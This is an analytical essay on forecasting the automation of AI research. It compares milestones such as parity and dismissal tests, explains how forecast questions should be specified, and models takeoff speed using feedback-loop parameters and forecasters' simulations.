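Forecast dates also depend on assumptions about government action. In August, the AI Futures Project's forecasters noticed that they hadn't been clear about whether they were allowing for it, and that some of them had been assuming there would be none. They decided that their forecasts would from then on assume AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. Greenblatt's forecasts allow for ordinary regulation but mostly leave out aggressive measures to slow AI down.

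Such conditions can move a forecast from above 50% to below it. If a forecaster gives a milestone a 60% chance without a deliberate slowdown and a 10% chance with one, and thinks a slowdown has a 25% chance of happening, the milestone's overall probability is 47.5%. A reader who missed the condition would wrongly conclude that the forecaster thought the milestone more likely than not.

### What a forecast question must specify

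Even after an event, it can be hard to tell whether a forecast came true. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". In October, FutureSearch (2026), an AI forecasting service, estimated a 43% chance that this announcement satisfied one forecasting question. The question required a system that OpenAI described as "autonomous", and it was unclear whether the announcement had described the system that way.

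FutureSearch gave about a 31% chance that Google DeepMind would report before the end of 2027 that a model had reached one of the company's thresholds for automated AI research. The AI Futures Project considers a Superhuman AI Researcher likely in 2027. Both forecasts could be reasonable, because DeepMind might not be the first company to reach that level, might judge its own model cautiously, or might not publish the result before the deadline.

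Public evidence of a milestone may also lag if a company doesn't quickly release its most powerful AI, as Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* points out. A forecaster who expects the milestone in late 2028 should therefore doubt that a question will resolve "yes" if it closes on 31 December that year and accepts only published evidence.

Suppose again that the chance of full automation by the deadline is 26%. If judges would recognise it in time in only half of those cases, and would wrongly announce it in 2% of the cases where it hadn't happened, the chance that they answer yes is 13% plus 1.5%, or 14.5%. The forecaster's answer has fallen by almost half, even though her view of the technology hasn't changed.

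A question about the dismissal test might read as follows:

> On 31 December 2028, will at least one AI company be able to stop all human work on its AI research and keep at least 75% of its rate of progress over the following year? The question assumes that the company has the same computing power, that its AI systems have three months to prepare, and that it gets no extra research help from outside. Three independent evaluators with access to the company's records will decide the answer by 30 June 2029, regardless of whether the company has dismissed anyone.

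This wording makes clear that nobody has to lose a job, and it gives the evaluators six months to collect evidence. But they must still estimate a year of research that won't take place, so the wording should also specify the benchmarks and what happens if the evaluators can't agree. If governments might restrict AI research before 2028, the question should specify whether a restriction cancels it or just makes "no" more likely.

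Adapting the question to the zero-contribution test would require replacing the 75% with a limit on what the staff contribute, such as 1%, and specifying how confident the evaluators must be.

The most useful forecasts would come from asking the same people about several criteria on the same day. Each person would give probabilities for parity, for dismissal at 25%, 5% and 1%, and for an actual dismissal, by the end of 2028 and by the end of 2030. Anyone who gave the 5% limit a higher probability than the 25% limit would be contradicting themselves, so mistakes would be easy to spot. Comparing each person's answers across criteria would also show how much of the disagreement between forecasters comes from their definitions. At present, only Greenblatt's 30% and 26% allow this kind of comparison, and they cover two criteria and one date.

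## What each test implies about takeoff

A company could improve its AI slowly for years after passing either test. Many forecasters instead expect a *takeoff*, a period of rapid improvement that begins with automated AI research and ends with AI far beyond human ability, which they usually call *superintelligence*. The AI Futures Project defines superintelligence as AI that leads the best human at virtually every cognitive task by twice as much as the best human leads the median professional.

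### The feedback loop

Once AI does the research instead of people, each improvement in AI gives the company better researchers, or more of them on the same chips, and they work on the next improvement. Progress still may not accelerate, because ideas also get harder to find.

Forethought's note *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) describes the balance between these two effects with a number, *r*, which is how many times output doubles when the total research input so far doubles. Suppose AI systems have done 100 units of research and now do 10 more a month, so the total grows by 10% a month. When the total reaches 200, they must do 20 units a month to keep up that rate. If doubling the total has more than doubled their productivity, *r* is above 1 and growth speeds up, but if productivity has less than doubled, *r* is below 1 and growth slows down.

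Each doubling then takes *2^(1/r − 1)* times as long as the one before. The table shows how long ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold improvement, would take if the first took three months.

| *r* | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | twice as long | 256 years |
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 6 years |
| 1 | the same | 2.5 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 19 months |
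| 2 | 29% shorter | 10 months |

In reality *r* would change along the way. Forethought expects any acceleration to end eventually, as AI approaches physical limits and further improvements become too hard to find.

### Why it matters whether people are essential

Suppose a cycle of research takes 20 days: 12 for coding and analysis, five for running experiments, and three for the staff to decide what to do next. If AI learns to do the coding and analysis almost instantly, the cycle takes eight days and research is 2.5 times as fast. Further improvements in coding can't make research any faster while the experiments take five days and the same people need three days for their decisions. The models with essential human tasks have this kind of limit.

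If AI also learns to make the decisions almost instantly, humans no longer limit the pace of research. The cycle then takes five days, the time needed to run the experiments on the company's chips, and research is four times as fast as it was originally.

Strictly speaking, adequacy is enough to make people inessential. If the AI needed 300 days for decisions that take people three, it could continue alone, but it would have to become 100 times as fast before it could replace the staff without loss. A company that passes Cotra's test is much closer to that point. To keep at least 75% of the speed of the eight-day cycle, its AI must make the decisions in less than 5.7 days. Doubling the AI's speed at this one task would then make it faster than the staff.

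Ideas would still get harder to find. Suppose the first doubling of the AI's abilities takes ten of the five-day cycles, and each later doubling takes 20% more cycles than the last. The doublings then take 50, 60, 72 days and so on. Progress slows even though each cycle is permanently four times as fast as before. To reverse this, the AI would have to learn more from each experiment or run the experiments on fewer chips.

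Researchers have named the same limits. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. One company researcher expected human time to "drop out" as a constraint once AI could evaluate its own answers. Computing power came up as a possible limit in 11 of the interviews. Academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than company researchers were. Company researchers see the newest systems first, but some interviewees pointed out that AI companies have a commercial reason to exaggerate.

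The interviewers defined an intelligence explosion as a process that, past a certain point, sustains itself and "no longer requires human intervention". This is a dismissal test that sets no minimum speed for the AI working alone, though the definition also requires each improvement to come faster than the last.

### Where the count starts

The length of a takeoff depends on which milestone you measure it from. The next table follows an invented company until month 42, when it builds a superintelligence. Speeds in the table are multiples of what the staff could achieve without AI.

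| Month | Milestone | Speed of AI alone | Speed of staff and AI | Slowdown if the staff leave | Months to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Adequacy | 0.05 | 1.5 | 97% | 42 |
| 12 | Twice the unaided pace | 0.3 | 2 | 85% | 30 |
| 24 | Parity | 1.01 | 3 | 66% | 18 |
| 33 | Dismissal at 5% | 9.5 | 10 | 5% | 9 |
| 36 | Supremacy | 15.1 | 15 | none | 6 |

Takeoff would last three and a half years counted from adequacy, but six months counted from supremacy. The zero-contribution test is met shortly before supremacy, so counting from it would give six or seven months. A forecast of "under a year" would therefore be wrong if counted from adequacy and right if counted from either of the other two milestones, even though the events are the same.

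Forecasters can also seem to agree when they don't. If one expects takeoff to last 18 months from parity and another expects 18 months from supremacy, both may say it will last 18 months. But if the first forecaster has this company's timeline in mind, she expects only six months from supremacy.

The length of takeoff also depends on the endpoint. In episode 50 of the AXRP podcast, published in August 2026, Lifland's median time from the Automated Coder was about 1.25 years to AI that beats top human experts at virtually everything, and two years to superintelligence.

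*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists several more events that people might be timing, including AI taking over AI research with humans "functionally out of the loop". Mowshowitz doesn't think self-improvement begins at a single moment, but he finds it useful to speak of a point when it has clearly begun. That is reasonable for describing events afterwards, but a forecast needs a more definite starting point. Otherwise, two people could watch the same company and disagree by years about when its takeoff began.

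### Slow after adequacy, fast before dismissal

AI may reach adequacy while making almost no progress on its own. Suppose that in month 0 the invented company, with its staff, would take a year to double its AI's abilities. AI alone works at a thirtieth of that speed, so it would need 30 years. Even if *r* were 2, which makes each doubling 29% shorter than the last, the first ten doublings would take 99 years. Progress would accelerate throughout, but from such a slow start that nobody would call it a takeoff.

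The company's actual progress is much faster because it keeps its staff. If its speed rises steadily between the rows of the table, then in the 33 months before dismissing the staff would slow it by only 5%, it makes as much progress as it would in about nine years without AI. At parity it is already three times as fast as it would be without AI, but dismissing everyone would cut its speed by two thirds.

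Something similar may already be happening at Anthropic, which still relied on its researchers when METR estimated that its pace had doubled. Lifland and colleagues stress that AI's 1.7-fold contribution is a much bigger effect than making each employee 1.7 times as productive. With an *α* of 0.3, matching it would take almost six times as much labour. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up this large by November was below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model. Anyone who expects rapid progress only after a company passes a dismissal test could therefore be very late.

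### The AI Futures Project's simulations

The December 2025 version of the AI Futures Project's model divides the path to superintelligence into three stages. The first ends with the Automated Coder and the second with the Superhuman AI Researcher. In the third, AI improves itself without human help. The second stage goes faster if automated coding speeds up research a lot, or if the AI already has good research taste when the stage begins.

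By the third stage, further coding improvements make little difference, because the company doesn't have enough chips to run all the experiments it could write. The fastest takeoffs in the model therefore usually depend on research taste, which gets more out of each experiment. Each doubling of the AI's effect on research speed takes less time than the last if taste improves quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

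In the median case this condition is not met, and each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, for an *r* of about 0.8. Doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations. In 17%, they speed up at least as much as in the model behind *AI 2027*, where each doubling takes about 70% as long as the one before. These figures exclude growth in computing power, better coding and any upper limit to intelligence.

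The full model includes more chips and better coding, so it can produce a fast takeoff even when taste alone isn't enough. It gives a 38% chance that getting from superhuman coding to superintelligence is as quick as the older model's median. This is a separate result that happens to match the 38% of simulations in which doublings get faster through taste alone.

Lifland's own forecast was a 30% chance of going from the Automated Coder to superintelligence in under a year, and a 60% chance of under three years. With his estimates, the model gave 26% and 43%. He raised both figures mainly because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip production and the wider economy, and because companies with abundant AI labour could switch to research that needs fewer chips. On AXRP, he put the 80th percentile at around ten years, which leaves a 20% chance that takeoff takes longer than that.

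Lifland's 30% chance of a takeoff in under a year is counted from the Automated Coder. That milestone comes well before a company could dismiss its researchers, since an Automated Coder doesn't have to be able to choose experiments. Suppose AI needs eight months to go from automated coding to matching the best researchers, which makes it a Superhuman AI Researcher, and another eight to become superintelligent. That takeoff lasts 16 months from the Automated Coder, so it falls outside Lifland's 30%, but it lasts only eight months from the Superhuman AI Researcher. His chance of a takeoff in under a year from a dismissal test should therefore be higher than 30%.

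In August, Lifland and colleagues added a delay to the model. When researchers find a better training method, the company must train a new AI model before it benefits. This change made very fast takeoffs less likely. Brendan Halstead, another of the project's forecasters, worried that the model omits other unavoidable delays in research. In a quarter of his simulations, he set a minimum of six months between the Automated Coder and AI that matches top experts at nearly everything. He also set a maximum in many simulations, such as five years, because AI might speed up chip production.

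By November the group had become more confident of a fast takeoff. Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028, although they expected the Superhuman AI Researcher only in 2027. They must therefore think it quite possible that AI could automate all white-collar work within months after the Superhuman AI Researcher arrives. They also cite a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which superintelligence takes about a year if better software alone can keep progress accelerating.

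An early start and a fast takeoff tend to occur together in the project's model because some of the same assumptions produce both. Among simulations that reach superhuman coding in 2027, 35% have doublings that speed up more strongly than in the *AI 2027* model, compared with 17% of all simulations. Kokotajlo isn't sure this link is right. If the start came late, companies would have far more computing power by then, and takeoff might be extremely fast.

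### The slow-corporations argument

Greenblatt and Lifland estimate the initial speed-up from automated research by comparing three imaginary companies.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Best researchers | Today's median | Today's best | Today's best |
| Typical researcher | Today's median | Today's median | Close to today's best |
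| Total computing power | Same | Same | Same |

AutomatedCorp's 50 years represent one calendar year in which AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people. SlowCorp gets as much total compute in its week as NormalCorp gets in its year, so the companies differ only in their labour.

Greenblatt thinks NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match all of SlowCorp's progress. AutomatedCorp's labour improves on NormalCorp's by a similar amount, so he argues that its research should also be at least ten times as fast, and his best guess is about 20 times. Anyone who thinks AutomatedCorp would be only slightly faster than NormalCorp would need to explain why NormalCorp is so much faster than SlowCorp.

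AutomatedCorp's workforce is 50 times as large as NormalCorp's, which is five times as large as SlowCorp's. The ratios differ to account for extra workers adding less as a company grows. If research speed rises with headcount to the power of 0.7 for small workforces and 0.3 for large ones, each increase multiplies research speed by a little over three.

The main objection is that companies may already have roughly the right balance of researchers and compute. Greenblatt compares this to growing wheat, where a farm that loses most of its water will lose most of its crop, but extra water won't help much without more land. As an illustration, suppose research speed is the harmonic mean of labour and compute, which both start at 1. Cutting labour to a fiftieth then makes research about 25 times slower, while multiplying it by 50 makes research only about twice as fast.

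Greenblatt replies that research has never depended on one narrow balance. The compute behind AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012, and the field has kept making progress. Companies also can't hire people who think 50 times as fast, so they have never been able to find the best balance between speed of thought and chips. He imagines aliens who think 50 times as slowly as we do and ask whether thinking at our speed would help them. They would be wrong to conclude that it wouldn't, and he sees no particular reason why returns should suddenly diminish at our speed.

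This is a good reply to someone who merely assumes that today's balance is ideal, but a weaker one to evidence that experiments already limit research. The field had more compute every year, but it also trained larger models that needed larger experiments, so we can't tell from its history what would happen if labour grew enormously while chips stayed fixed. Greenblatt accepts that experiments varying the amount of labour could settle the matter.

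AutomatedCorp is also far past the point where a company would pass a dismissal test. Its AI systems supply as much thinking time as ten million people. In the earlier model of interchangeable labour, a company of 100 people could pass Cotra's test with AI that did the work of 62. Even if the whole argument is right, it gives no reason to expect a twentyfold speed-up at a company that only just passes.

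If AI like AutomatedCorp's sped up research 20-fold before 2032, Greenblatt would expect at least three years' worth of overall AI progress in the following year. That minimum is far below 20 years' worth because the speed-up might not last, as improvements may become much harder to find.

### Could software keep accelerating on the same chips?

Forethought estimates *r* from past improvements in software. It cites estimates of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, about 1.4 for training image-recognition systems, and 3.5 for programs that solve logical problems. These measure only the reduction in computing needed to get the same result. AI research also produces new abilities, which raises the estimate for AI, while limited compute for experiments lowers it. One estimate that tries to include both effects is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, and another ranges from 0.5 to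 2.

Forethought concludes that software improvements alone have about a 50% chance of sustaining acceleration if people don't intervene. That seems a fair summary of the mixed evidence, but *r* could be anywhere from 0.5 to 2, a range that allows very different takeoffs.

The compute objection applies here too. In the past, the number of researchers and the number of chips usually grew together, so some of the progress credited to labour may have come from chips. The estimate of 1.2 already includes some allowance for this, but it could be too small. If labour deserved only half the credit assumed in that estimate, the true *r* would be 0.6, and each doubling would take 59% longer than the last.

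In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), five current or former researchers from leading AI companies considered replacing each employee of a company with 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, which would multiply the company's labour by 900. The supply of chips for experiments would keep growing at the usual rate, and the company would have separate chips to run the copies. Most of the researchers named the time needed to run experiments as the main obstacle. One said experiments were already waiting in a queue for compute.

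They still estimated that progress would be 2 to 20 times as fast. If 900 times the labour makes research twice as fast, *α* is about 0.1, and if it makes research 20 times as fast, about 0.44. METR's assumptions imply a similar range for *α*.

The researchers suggested several ways to get more out of the same chips. AI could catch subtle mistakes before an experiment starts, watch the results constantly and stop runs that aren't working. It could also work on improvements that need few chips, such as the software that helps a model use tools. Or it could test ideas on small models, though some methods work only on large ones. For example, one researcher said learning from human feedback may not help GPT-2 even though it helps GPT-4.

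These suggestions are a reasonable answer to the claim that scarce chips rule out any large speed-up. If AI learned five times as much from each experiment, research could go five times as fast with no new chips. But a company can eliminate a wasted experiment only once, so to keep accelerating, the AI would have to keep finding new ways to save compute. The researchers disagreed about how much room for improvement there was, and one thought many people already choose experiments about as well as the noisy results allow. Their range of views is a rough guide at best, because there were only five interviewees, recruited through professional contacts in March 2024.

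If chips hold research back, AI could help make more of them. Forethought thinks better chip designs would probably sustain acceleration by themselves (about 65%), and that robots building chip factories very likely would (about 80%). It puts the chance of acceleration at about 90% with all three loops working together. But a company could pass the dismissal test and then wait years for chips that people at other companies still design and manufacture.

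### What an announcement would say about speed

If a company announces that it has passed the dismissal test with a slowdown of less than 25%, and outside evaluators agree, an observer should consider a fast takeoff more likely, because human working time will soon stop limiting the company's research. The announcement reveals little about how fast that research is now. In the model of interchangeable labour, a company can pass when AI has made its research only 16% faster, while another company that passes might be 20 times as fast as it would be without AI.

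Finding that the staff add nothing would be stronger evidence about how the AI compares with people, but it could also mean that the company is short of chips. In the earlier harmonic-mean example with one unit of compute, doubling the AI labour after the staff had left would make research only 1% faster, so better AI researchers, or more of them, would do little to start a takeoff. With 100 units of compute, the same doubling would make research 50% faster. An observer should therefore ask how much research sped up when the company last added AI labour without adding chips for experiments.

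A company that fails both tests may still be improving its AI very quickly, as the invented company was at parity. Evaluators could learn more about takeoff by measuring how long the pace of progress takes to double. If one doubling takes 12 months and the next takes eight, and the pattern continues, the third will take a little over five months. If the second takes 15 months, the loop is probably weakening. Evaluators would also need to know how many chips the company added in each period, because a large new data centre could shorten a doubling even if the AI had become no better at research.
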